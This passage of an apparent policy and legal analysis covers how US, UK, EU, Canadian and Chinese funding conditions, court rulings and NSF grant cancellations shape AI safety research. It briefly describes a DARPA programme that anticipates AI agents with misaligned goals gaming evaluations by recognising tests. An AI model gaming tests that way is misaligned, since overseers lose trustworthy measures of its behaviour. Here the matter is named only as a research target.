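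Outsiders know much less about the terms on which the Chinese state supports particular safety bodies. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Four months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about it. There is no known equivalent of DSIT's sample agreement to show whether the association's members can publish unwelcome findings or what happens to their money if priorities change.

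### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions about origin, viewpoint, discretion and reach to one condition from each system. The Chinese condition is a duty on institutions rather than a grant term, but publicly funded teams must meet it.

| | EU gender equality plan | Canadian rule on affiliations | Chinese second ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing law or current programme? | Commission funding rules, which a later Commission can change | Government policy, with lists that officials can revise | National rules issued by government bodies |
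| Depends on viewpoint or result? | No | No: it depends on current jobs and support | Not on paper, but it covers technology that can sway opinion |
| Who decides? | The institution declares that it has a plan, and the Commission can check | Federal officials write the list; funders and Public Safety Canada check compliance | Outside experts, whom the authorities convene |
| Reaches beyond the funded work? | Yes: the whole institution | Yes: team members' other posts and support | Yes: it applies whoever pays |

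All three conditions affect more than the funded project, but the burden they impose varies widely. A university can write one gender equality plan and use it for hundreds of grants. The Canadian rule may force a scientist to choose between two jobs. It is also the most likely of the three to change with foreign policy, because officials can add a university to the list without a vote in Parliament.

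Of the three systems, China's review comes closest to judging the research itself. Suppose a team wants to train a chatbot to change people's minds about a new tax, to learn how to protect people from such systems. A French university could apply for EU money once it had a gender equality plan and had passed the usual ethics checks. A Canadian university would also have to check its team members' affiliations. A Chinese university would have to submit the experiment to experts convened by the authorities, who might themselves support the tax.

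## What courts allow governments to require

American researchers can challenge some funding conditions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court lets the government choose what it pays for, but does not let it use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. NSF could therefore fund research on how AI models help hackers and decline to fund research on chatbots' political bias, but it could not make the researchers it funds promise to stop criticising the president's AI policy in their own time.

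Most disputes over research grants since 2025 fall between those examples, because agencies have ended grants they had already awarded. Researchers have also had to argue about which court may hear their case. The choice of court can determine whether a laboratory gets its money back while it still has staff.

### Three rulings on funding and speech

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a 1988 health department rule for clinic projects funded by a federal family planning programme. The rule barred the projects from counselling patients about abortion, referring them for one or advocating it. Clinics and doctors argued that this discriminated against a viewpoint, but the majority reasoned that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of the other". Staff could still discuss abortion in work the programme did not fund,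 so long as the clinic kept that work physically and financially separate. The majority added that the government has less freedom to control speech through funding at universities, which are a traditional place for free expression.

In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), four performance artists challenged a law that told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency and respect" when awarding grants. Congress had passed the law after public anger over exhibitions the endowment had funded. The Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one, reasoning that an arts funder rejects most applications and cannot choose among them without judging their content. The artists had challenged the law as a whole rather than a particular refusal, and the Court warned that it would face "a different case" if the endowment used its grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

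*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) involved money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. Congress forbade recipients to spend it on promoting prostitution and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several organisations challenged only the required policy, partly because they feared alienating the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two because it controlled speech outside the programme. An organisation that professes a belief to get a grant cannot credibly say the opposite with its own money. In 2020 the Court held that foreign organisations working abroad cannot claim this protection. A British partner on an American grant would therefore probably have to rely on its American colleagues to sue.

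Under these rulings, NSF could forbid a team from using a deception research grant to study fairness. It could probably prefer applicants whose work serves national security. It could not require the team's university to declare that fairness research is ideological.

### The University of California case

None of the three rulings settled whether an agency may end a grant midway because it dislikes the views the project promotes. The most important recent decision on that question is *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. In April 2025 NSF, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the University of California form letters ending research grants. NSF wrote that the awards were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". Six researchers sued in June on behalf of colleagues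 in the same position. One of them, Jedda Foreman, had an NSF grant to help science education institutions hold conversations about racial equity.

Nineteen days later, the trial judge, Rita Lin, ordered the agencies to restore the grants. Her order protected two overlapping groups of researchers. One group had lost grants because of President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the other had received form letters that gave no reason specific to their project.

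In May 2026 the appeals court upheld the order for the DEI group. It accepted that the government may close a programme it no longer wants, but the agencies had kept their programmes open and singled out individual grants because of the views they thought the recipients held. NSF had found grants "through keyword searches and analytics", and its choices suggested that it had searched for words such as "equity" and "justice". In July, *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reported that federal agencies had admitted using keywords to screen and end more than a thousand of the university's grants.

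The government appealed to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that viewpoint always matters in competitive funding. President Biden's administration had favoured projects that advanced racial equity, the petition said, so Trump's could favour colour-blind ones. It added that a president could surely tell every agency to stop funding projects that advocate racial superiority, and that the researchers remained free to express their views with their own resources.

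Both sides can find support in *Finley*. The Supreme Court said that the competitive process set arts grants apart from a fund open to all student groups, where officials must stay neutral between viewpoints. The appeals court played this down, and the government has the better reading of that passage. But the Supreme Court also said that the government may not aim to suppress dangerous ideas "even in the provision of subsidies". That warning would mean little if the government could end any grant for promoting the wrong view. Reason's *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules*, a commentary on the appeals court's decision, fairly called this area of law "complicated".

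On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. No justice publicly dissented (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026). The refusal leaves the decision in place but does not endorse it, so courts outside the nine states may still disagree. The ruling is also preliminary, since it holds only that the terminations "likely" violated the First Amendment. The lawsuit continues before Judge Lin, who has yet to rule on grants that the Energy Department ended (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). The researchers have settled with the EPA.

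Estimates of the money at stake differ because they cover different grants. The Justice Department counted about $59 million left on the NSF and NEH grants in its appeal. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to cancel UC research grants over DEI*, estimated that lower courts had ordered roughly a billion dollars restored to the university. Judge Lin had issued a further order covering grants from the health, defence and transportation departments.

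*Thakur* protects some AI research better than other AI research. The appeals court treated DEI as a viewpoint because the term conveys that it is wrong to exclude disadvantaged groups. A judge might say the same of a project to make a hiring model fairer. A project that only measures whether the model favours some applicants looks more like a neutral topic, because it could find that the model does or that it doesn't. Its team would have a better argument if it could show that officials ended the grant because they assumed the team held a particular view. Research on deceptive AI models has no obvious viewpoint, so *Thakur* would probably give little help to a team that lost a grant for it.

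Applicants have less protection than grant holders. According to the researchers' complaint, NSF funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year. So an official who rejected a proposal for its viewpoint could usually point to a competing project with better scores, and the applicant would struggle to prove the real reason.

### Why the choice of court can matter more

The California researchers who relied only on the form letters lost in the appeals court. They had argued that the agencies acted arbitrarily. That claim is easier for most scientists to make than viewpoint discrimination, because they need to show only that officials failed to give a reasoned explanation, not that officials disliked an opinion. The appeals court held that Judge Lin probably had no power to hear the claim because of a Supreme Court order issued nine months earlier, and it did not decide whether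 the letters were arbitrary.

That order, in the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), concerned grant terminations at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In February 2025 NIH began telling its staff to end grants related to DEI, gender identity or COVID-19, and it eventually cancelled thousands. It had ended fewer than six grants early from 2012 to January 2025, according to testimony in the case. Researchers, unions and 16 states sued. A trial judge in Massachusetts found the policy and the terminations arbitrary, partly because NIH had never defined DEI, and set both aside.

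On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the part of his ruling that restored the grants but left in place the part that struck down the policy. Four justices would have suspended the whole ruling and four would have suspended none of it, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote decided the outcome.

Barrett based her reasoning on the limits of the right to sue the United States. People can do so only where Congress has consented, and the terms of that consent vary by type of claim. A federal district court can cancel an arbitrary agency policy. But if a claim rests on a contract with the government and seeks more than $10,000, it generally belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. She concluded that a demand to restore a grant is a contract claim of that kind.

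| Researcher's argument | Court | What the court can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Award money, but generally not order the agency to resume the grant | The agreement is usually with the university |
| The written policy was arbitrary | District court | Cancel the policy | The grant stays cancelled |
| The termination punished a viewpoint | District court, at least under *Thakur* | Order the agency to restore the grant while the case continues | The researcher must show that viewpoint was the reason |

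Suppose NSF ends a safety team's grant with $300,000 left to spend. The university sues in the Court of Federal Claims and wins some of the money two years later. By then the postdoctoral researcher has joined a company, the doctoral student has changed topic, and the AI model they were studying is obsolete. A district court could have kept the team together by issuing a temporary order within three weeks, so this team would have been better off with a weaker case there than a stronger one in the Court of Federal Claims.

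The university may also decide not to sue, perhaps because it has hundreds of other federal grants to protect. The researcher could then have no court that can hear the claim. Judge Morgan Christen, who joined the appeals court's decision in *Thakur*, wrote separately that a researcher without a contract may be unable to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. She added that this would not give the district court power to hear the claim, because the law does not guarantee that every plaintiff can sue in federal court.

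Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the Supreme Court was sending researchers on a "likely futile, multivenue quest for complete relief". A statute can also stop a plaintiff from pursuing cases in both courts at once if they rest on much the same facts. Barrett replied that each court can fully decide the claims that belong to it, and that Congress often makes people who sue the government choose between partial remedies. Barrett's reading is legally respectable, but it leaves researchers little chance of a quick remedy unless they have a constitutional claim.

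The Court's reasoning about harm also makes it harder for researchers to get urgent help from courts. Researchers normally seek such help by showing that their project cannot survive without the grant. The majority counted this against them, because people who cannot continue without the money presumably could not repay it if the government eventually won.

Barrett's distinction also gives officials a reason to avoid writing policies down. Researchers can ask a district court to cancel a memo ordering agency staff to end fairness grants, but if an official gives the same order by telephone, researchers may be able to challenge only the individual terminations. In September 2026, in a separate case about closing federal programmes, judges on the federal appeals court in Boston suggested that the administration had deliberately avoided written guidance, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints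 Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*.

The NIH order was meant to last through the government's appeal, which was apparently still pending in mid-March 2026, when the plaintiffs notified the Boston court of a helpful new Ninth Circuit decision (American Public Health Association, *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had held that a challenge to the State Department's termination of certain cooperative agreements was not a contract claim. The decision may help some research centres funded through cooperative agreements, which resemble grants except that the agency takes a larger part in the work. It did not save the form-letter group in *Thakur* two months later. Woolhandler (2026) argues that the trial judge in the NIH case was right, because American law has traditionally required officials not to act arbitrarily when they handle contracts and grants.

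### Harvard's funding

Harvard's case tests whether the government can use the NIH order to defeat a free speech claim. In April 2025 the university rejected the administration's demands to change its governance and policies, and the government then froze and terminated Harvard's research funding. Officials said they were responding to antisemitism on campus. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation and restored more than $2.6 billion (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). She found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews.

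The retaliation claim does not depend on the subject of the funded projects. A Harvard team studying AI models' reasoning could have lost its grant because the university's president refused a demand about governance. As with the prostitution policy in the 2013 case, the government was using research money as leverage over something outside the research. A California court reasoned similarly when it found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

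The government's main argument changed on appeal. On 5 October 2026 its lawyer, Michael Velchik, told three judges in Boston that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that Harvard's rights came from its contracts. He cited Barrett's opinion to argue that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that the university wanted an order, which only a district court could give, to stop the government from withholding money as punishment in future. He said it was not asking for a refund.

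The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that the judges seemed unpersuaded by the government. Judge Sandra Lynch pointed out that civil rights law has a procedure for withdrawing funds from a university that tolerates discrimination, and that officials had not investigated or made findings. No ruling had been reported by early December. If Harvard wins, universities in other regions will be able to cite a second appeals court decision when they seek to restore grants on constitutional grounds. If it loses because it sued in the wrong court, an agency could punish a university for its speech and keep the dispute away from judges who can order quick relief.

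### A rewritten research plan

A requirement that researchers change subject would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. If NSF offered a team studying deception another year of funding only for work on malicious software, it would be choosing what to fund, much as the health department did in *Rust*. The university might argue that NSF had broken the existing agreement, but it would probably have to bring that claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

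A required change to a project becomes legally doubtful if it removes an opinion or a likely result. Suppose NSF told a team testing a hiring model to stop comparing applicants by race, on the grounds that such comparisons promote DEI. The team could cite *Thakur*, since NSF would be altering one project within a continuing programme because of a view it attributed to the researchers. NSF could answer that the team could still make the comparison with other money. NSF would find it far harder to defend an instruction to report that the model was fair, whatever the data showed.

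NIST's 2025 changes to its consortium agreement are easier to defend legally. Members had agreed in advance that NIST could amend the terms. The government may also choose its own message when it uses private speakers to deliver it, and consortium members help draft NIST's documents. In *Thakur*, officials did not argue that university grants conveyed the government's message. That argument would be stronger for the consortium, though not for research that members do independently.

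Agencies also need authority from Congress to impose terms on grants. In August 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel mostly upheld an order blocking new terms on transport and housing grants to local governments. The terms barred using the money to promote "gender ideology" or "illegal immigration", and the agencies had likely exceeded their powers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms*. Trump's August 2025 order on grants contains similar bans. But the result for research grants could differ because NSF has broad statutory power to support science.

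### A duty to clear opinion articles

Courts would probably uphold NIST's request that consortium members submit draft opinion articles if it covered only confidential test results or claims to speak for the consortium. They would probably strike down a rule that covered everything members' staff wrote about AI, because it would control speech that NIST had not paid for, as did the policy requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. Courts are also especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before people speak, above all when officials set no criteria or deadline.

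In 1991, a federal trial court in Washington decided a closely comparable case. Stanford University had won a federal contract for research on an artificial heart but objected to a clause that let officials block publication of preliminary results. The court struck down the clause, even though it covered results the government had paid for. Other courts do not have to follow that decision, but it came after *Rust* and applied the Supreme Court's caution about universities.

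The First Amendment also limits conditions on non-cash benefits, such as a role in drafting standards, so NIST would have a weak defence if it replied that members joined voluntarily and receive no money. If NIST argued instead that clearance was only a request, a court might refuse to rule until the agency had punished somebody.

### A termination because priorities changed

If NSF ended a project on AI deception to spend more on AI for manufacturing, the First Amendment would probably not help the research team. Governments are free to change their research priorities, and NSF's award terms already allow it to terminate awards based on agency priorities. The university could dispute whether that term applied or whether NSF had followed its own rules, most likely in the Court of Federal Claims.

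The result could differ if "priorities" meant opposition to a viewpoint. In the nine western states, *Thakur* gives a team that lost its grant for this reason a strong claim and a court that can restore the grant. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*, a law firm's note, called *Thakur* the first major appeals court ruling to reinstate terminated grants since the NIH order. Elsewhere the outcome is uncertain. In August 2026 the Justice Department was still arguing to Judge Lin that the First Amendment does not apply to competitive grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*.

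Evidence of an agency's motive is likely to matter as much as legal doctrine. The California researchers benefited from public orders against DEI, an announcement in which the EPA boasted of cancelling DEI grants, and records of keyword searches. An agency that wrote only "priorities have changed" and kept no list of keywords would be much harder to beat in court, even if its officials had the same motive.

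### Britain's two systems

In Britain, researchers' legal protection depends on who awards the grant. The Haldane principle holds that researchers, not ministers, should choose which projects to fund. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 includes a version of it, under which decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers must have regard to this principle when they fund UK Research and Innovation or direct how it spends its grant.

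The principle leaves ministers free to set broad priorities. They could give UKRI £50 million for AI in medicine and nothing extra for AI safety. They would find it much harder to justify instructing UKRI to reject one professor's study of deceptive models after reviewers had ranked it first. But ministers only have a duty to "have regard" to the principle, which means they must consider it properly but may depart from it for a good reason.

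The protection is less certain in the 2026 call for time on Britain's public supercomputers, where a joint team from UKRI and the ministry makes the final decision after peer review. If that team only checked eligibility and allocated computing time, its role would be consistent with the principle. But if ministry officials overruled the reviewers because they disliked a safety project, the applicant could argue that ministers were making a decision that expert evaluation should guide under the Act.

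UK AISI's grants fall under different rules because the institute is part of a ministry. Ministers can fund research under other powers, including the Science and Technology Act 1965, and the Haldane duty in the 2017 Act does not cover those grants. The Alignment Project uses expert reviewers because its funders chose to, so a minister could change that without breaching the duty. UKRI also funds the project, so two teams in the same round might have different legal protection depending on which body pays them.

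General public law applies to a ministry's grants. A researcher can ask a court to review whether the minister had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and made a rational decision. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires ministers to respect freedom of expression and to justify any restriction as proportionate.

In Britain, a duty to get every article on AI cleared would be vulnerable under the Human Rights Act. DSIT's sample agreement contains no such duty. A court would probably uphold both the rewritten plan and the termination over changed priorities, because the agreement allows them. Judges are often reluctant to review a public body's decision under a contract without evidence of bad faith or an improper purpose. If the researcher won, the court would usually send the decision back to the minister, who could end the grant again for a lawful reason.

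## Evidence on which safety questions are studied

Whether a funding condition is lawful does not determine how much it affects what researchers study. To show that a condition changed AI safety research, an analyst would have to find that the mix of topics funded or published shifted when the terms changed, and by more than budgets, fashion and technical progress explain. A comparison group helps separate these causes. If the number of papers on unfair outputs fell by half at American universities after April 2025 but held steady at British ones, American policy would be a plausible cause. If it fell by half in both countries, researchers had probably moved on to newer topics, such as AI agents.

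Even if a decline is real, the work may have stopped, or researchers may have continued it under another label or with another funder's money. Counting words in grant abstracts cannot show which happened, but other records could.

| What happened | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Work stopped | The team publishes nothing more on the topic, and no other grant for it appears |
| Work was relabelled | The team keeps its methods and data, but its titles and abstracts use new terms |
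| Work moved | Later papers on the topic acknowledge a different funder |

Nobody seems to have traced AI safety projects in this way. The evidence comes instead from cancelled grants, a few lists of new awards, surveys of scientists, and studies of medical, economic and climate research.

### The grants that NSF ended

NSF announced new priorities on 18 April 2025 and cancelled hundreds of grants that it considered out of line with them. NSF (2025) wrote that projects with an impact "limited to subgroups of people" defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, did not serve its priorities. It allowed exceptions where the characteristic was "intrinsic to the research question". A team comparing how a hiring model treats men and women could therefore argue that it should keep its grant.

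NSF was more restrictive about research on misinformation. It would not support work "with the goal of combating" misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech and advance "a preferred narrative". Read narrowly, this rules out funding for tools that suppress posts but not for a study of why chatbots invent facts. But when NSF explained which awards it had ended, it listed misinformation and disinformation, without qualification, beside DEI and environmental justice. It refused to consider appeals because, it said, it had not accused anyone of breaking the terms of a grant.

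The first wave of NSF cancellations covered about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). NSF's list of cancelled grants eventually included 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026). The $1.4 billion presumably includes money universities had already received.

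On 29 August 2025, Grant Witness, a volunteer-run database, listed 1,552 NSF grants as cancelled, with an estimated $860 million unspent, and another 417 as "possibly reinstated" (Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025)). About a fifth of the affected grants had therefore been restored, at least on paper. The organisers do not call a grant fully reinstated until they have proof that payments have resumed. They have a personal stake, since one of the two founders lost his own grants in the cuts, but they check researchers' reports against federal spending records.

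The estimate of lost money rose from $693 million in Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) to $762 million in June. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) explains that the total rose because the organisers had begun counting the amount unspent when each grant was first disrupted, so the increase does not measure new cuts.

Whether researchers got their grants back depended partly on where they worked. The court order in *Thakur* protected researchers at the University of California, and other universities reached settlements. A misinformation project in Los Angeles could therefore resume while a nearly identical one in Colorado stayed cancelled. Because this difference was accidental, an analyst could usefully compare what the two groups published afterwards.

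### How many of the grants concerned AI safety

No one has published a count of cancelled NSF grants on AI fairness, deception or other safety topics. Nextgov has a partial count for misinformation. It found that nearly two dozen of the 430 grants cancelled in the first wave, or roughly 5%, were for projects on disinformation, election security and related subjects. The first wave also included work on detecting deepfakes.

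The terminations differed in how much research was lost. NSF ended an $881,188 project at MIT on why people believe false claims on social media and how to correct them. The project had begun in July 2021 and had about ten weeks left (The Tech, *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants*, 2025), so the team had probably done most of the work. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. She had thought the grant was "totally safe". NSF gave her no explanation, and she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason (Zimmer and Miller, 2025).

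Two cancelled grants paid for GenderMag, a project on gender and software design that is close to AI fairness research but deals with software in general. According to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026), some researchers in the field changed direction to keep supporting their students. The paper also cites a fall of about 10% in publications between 2024 and 2025, based on Google Scholar. That figure is weak evidence because Google Scholar keeps adding papers after a year ends, and many papers published in 2025 reported earlier work.

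Most of the cancelled grants had nothing to do with AI safety. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), a student analysis of 1,986 terminations, found that 813 came from NSF's education directorate. A keyword search flagged 68.3% of all the cancelled grants as focused on DEI, and 56.7% of those in computer science. The analysis did not measure the share of NSF's surviving grants that contained the same keywords, so it does not show how much more likely a flagged grant was to be cancelled.

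Keywords also pick out unrelated projects. One project that NSF or NIH cancelled in 2025 studied immune cells in the retina, which its abstract described as remarkably diverse, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. The reason for the cancellation is unclear, but officials appear to have worked partly from a list. Slightly more than half of the NSF grants cancelled by May 2025 had appeared in an October 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, according to Education Week (2025). The report named 3,483 grants that Cruz considered to promote DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives".

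Some cancellations punished a university rather than a topic. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the grants on NSF's list of cancellations in May 2025 belonged to Harvard, including research on supernovae and miniature chemical computers. Studies of how cancellations affected particular topics should exclude these grants, because the loss of a Harvard grant on AI deception that month would not be evidence of the government's view of deception research.

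A proper count of cancelled grants by topic is feasible. Grant Witness publishes descriptions of the cancelled projects, and Tarar and colleagues downloaded about 90,000 NSF award records from 2018 to 2025. Two people could sort the computer science and social science abstracts into topics such as fairness, misinformation, misuse and deception, without knowing which grants NSF had cancelled, and then calculate the cancellation rate for each topic. The rate matters more than the number because losing two dozen misinformation grants would have ended most of the NSF-funded work on that topic if only 30 were active, but only a small share of it if 400 were.

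That count would still miss suspensions, which public grant records do not show. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross (2026) pointed out in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that two of the 18 had been cancelled in 2025 and then restored under *Thakur*. NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025.

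### What the US government has funded since

NSF's clearest investment in AI safety predates these cuts. In February 2023 it opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the programme sought systems that researchers could show to be safe "with high levels of confidence", and methods for monitoring those systems and interpreting their internal logic.

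NSF announced that the first 11 awards totalled $10.9 million. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world or the mathematics of controlling them: self-driving cars, home robots, power grids and systems that learn by trial and error. One team planned to test driving software in rare but realistic situations. Only two projects dealt mainly with generative AI. A Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check the output of text-generating systems. The UCLA and Illinois project was the only one whose summary mentioned preventing bias and discrimination.

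The programme's last deadline for proposals was in January 2024 (NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023)), a year before President Trump returned to office, so his policies cannot have ended it. The emphasis on robots and power grids was also chosen under President Biden, or perhaps just reflected what computer scientists were proposing in early 2023, when chatbots had only recently become popular.

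The nearest successor is AI Forge, which NSF developed with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and help from CAISI. It funds university research on interpretability, control (ways to make AI systems reliably carry out human intentions) and resistance to attack. All three topics come from the AI Action Plan, so in this case a political priority created money for safety research. The plan also included an instruction for NIST to remove misinformation from its risk guidance.

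The agenda in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is close to the concerns of researchers who study misaligned AI. It calls for secure test environments that assume an AI agent may have learned goals different from its operator's, evaluations that capable agents cannot "game" by recognising that they are being tested, and tools that trace why an agent took a particular series of actions. Universities are to get access to the most advanced models and large amounts of computing, which the 2023 awards did not advertise.

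The challenges, however, are chosen for national security. Eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to select them at a workshop in January 2026. Fairness is not one of the three research areas. A team that used to test home robots could probably apply with the same methods, but would have to explain why soldiers or intelligence analysts need them.

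It is too early to judge what AI Forge will produce. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, although the first application round had already closed.

For computing time, no one has published a count of the safety projects among the more than 800 that NAIRR has supported. An analyst would need each project's title, abstract, GPU hours and the call it answered. Safety projects should have been common among the first awards, because the first call was mainly about safety. It would be more informative to compare awards under the general call of May 2024 with those under the shorter list of priorities in use by January 2026. A fall in safety projects might still reflect many more applications from biologists and chemists who had started to use AI, so the analyst would also need the rejected proposals.

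### From societal risks to alignment in Britain

The subjects of UK AISI's grants changed more visibly. Its first programme, announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, was for "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on the surrounding society and infrastructure. The institute chose 20 projects. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, a few weeks after the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute, and concentrated on four security challenges. The Alignment Project came in July.

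This order of events fits the view that the government had lost interest in societal harms. But the systemic programme was the institute's first grant programme, and officials may have planned only one round. The Challenge Fund also kept part of the earlier subject, since its description warns of disruption if AI fails in financial markets, health care or energy grids. By 2025, several governments, companies and charities were willing to share the cost of alignment research, which would have made it attractive to an institute whatever its politics.

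The UK AI Security Institute's overview does not break down the Alignment Project's 60 or so awards by topic. It mentions disciplines from computer science to cognitive science and grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. Identifying what research the project funded would require the title, summary and value of each award, sorted by the research areas in the original call. A similar list for the 20 systemic grants would show whether any of those teams later moved into alignment. Such a move would be direct evidence that the institute's money had drawn people from one safety question to another.

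Alignment researchers also lack secure public funding. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What researchers say they changed

Surveys can detect projects that researchers dropped before any funder saw them. SciOPS, a panel run from Arizona State University, received answers from 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields that included computer science. More than a third had abandoned plans to work on at least one topic since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or career. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, by Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson in The Conversation, reports that almost half had reframed a topic. According to SciOPS, 55% had edited keywords in proposals.

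With 280 answers, the figure for keywords has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the error could be larger if worried scientists were more likely to reply. The larger problem is that a scientist who gave up one minor idea counts the same as one who closed a laboratory. The published summaries do not separate computer scientists from biologists, and no earlier survey shows how many scientists dropped topics for political reasons before 2025.

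In *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a survey by the research organisation Ithaka S+R (2026), 20% of respondents said they had avoided some topics because of state laws and policies. The share was 29% in states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts" or similar measures. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely to have changed their plans, and mathematicians were less likely. AI safety research probably spans that range. A proof about the limits of a training method is about as safe politically as any other mathematics, while a study of chatbots in schools may face pressures similar to those on education research.

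### What researchers published

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) has the strongest design of the available studies, and it measures behaviour instead of asking about it. It uses 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words that federal agencies were flagging, such as "equity" and "women". The study compares economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with economists at universities that depend on it less, before and after the lists appeared.

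Because "equity" can also mean company stock, Rohner and colleagues used a language model rather than a simple word search to pick out papers in which a flagged word referred to gender, race or the environment. The share of such papers fell by 2.5 percentage points at the heavily dependent universities relative to the others. If papers were spread evenly over the period, that amounts to roughly 45 papers in eighteen months.

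About half the decline came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, so economists seem to have changed what they studied as well as how they described it. Papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding also contributed to the decline, so economists may have been protecting future grants, or their universities, rather than obeying the terms of a grant they held.

When individual economists are followed and classified by their own university instead of by the whole team's, the fall shrinks to 1.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. The method also depends on the flagged words. Before 2025 these appeared in 85% of papers on gender or race but only 25% of papers on the environment, so it would have missed many changes in environmental research.

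Someone could repeat this study for AI safety fairly cheaply, because AI researchers also release most of their papers before peer review. A classifier would sort papers into safety topics by content rather than vocabulary. If the number of papers on fairness fell at universities that depend on federal funding while the number on deception did not, politics would be a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in safety. Companies publish much of the research on advanced models, so the analyst would have to count company papers separately.

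### Work that continued under other words

Climate research gives a simple example of relabelling. The number of NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to a count published by Government Executive (2026). Budgets explain only part of this drop. NSF made about 25% fewer new research awards in 2025, according to SciPinion's *The State of Science Funding in 2026*, which alone would have left about 670 climate grants. NSF staff also approved fewer climate grants. But mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period, and Trent Ford, Illinois's state climatologist, said he had begun to use such phrases in his own proposals, although not naming climate change "feels dirty".

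Researchers may start to do this before any rule requires it. In a study of 17,701 grant abstracts described by BMJ Group, words associated with diversity fell by 51% between October and November 2024, the month Trump won the election and two months before he took office. Some of that fall may be ordinary monthly fluctuation, since the drop over the whole period from January 2024 to June 2025 was only 25%. Stronger evidence comes from the 1,967 grants with abstracts from both 2024 and 2025, where diversity words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

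The most detailed evidence on relabelling concerns NIH. In March 2025 the agency told staff to ask for "DEI language" to be removed from some grants that did not support DEI activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the summaries of continuing grants in 2024 and 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries with politically sensitive terms, 39.7% lost all of them within a year, compared with fewer than 0.1% the year before.

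NIH uses software to classify grants by subject from their summaries and report its spending on each subject. Among continuing grants in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. NIH was still funding the grants that dropped out. Reviewers examined 50 of these grants and judged that 42 had met the category's definition in 2024. An official relying on the spending totals could therefore have wrongly concluded that scientists had stopped studying the subject.

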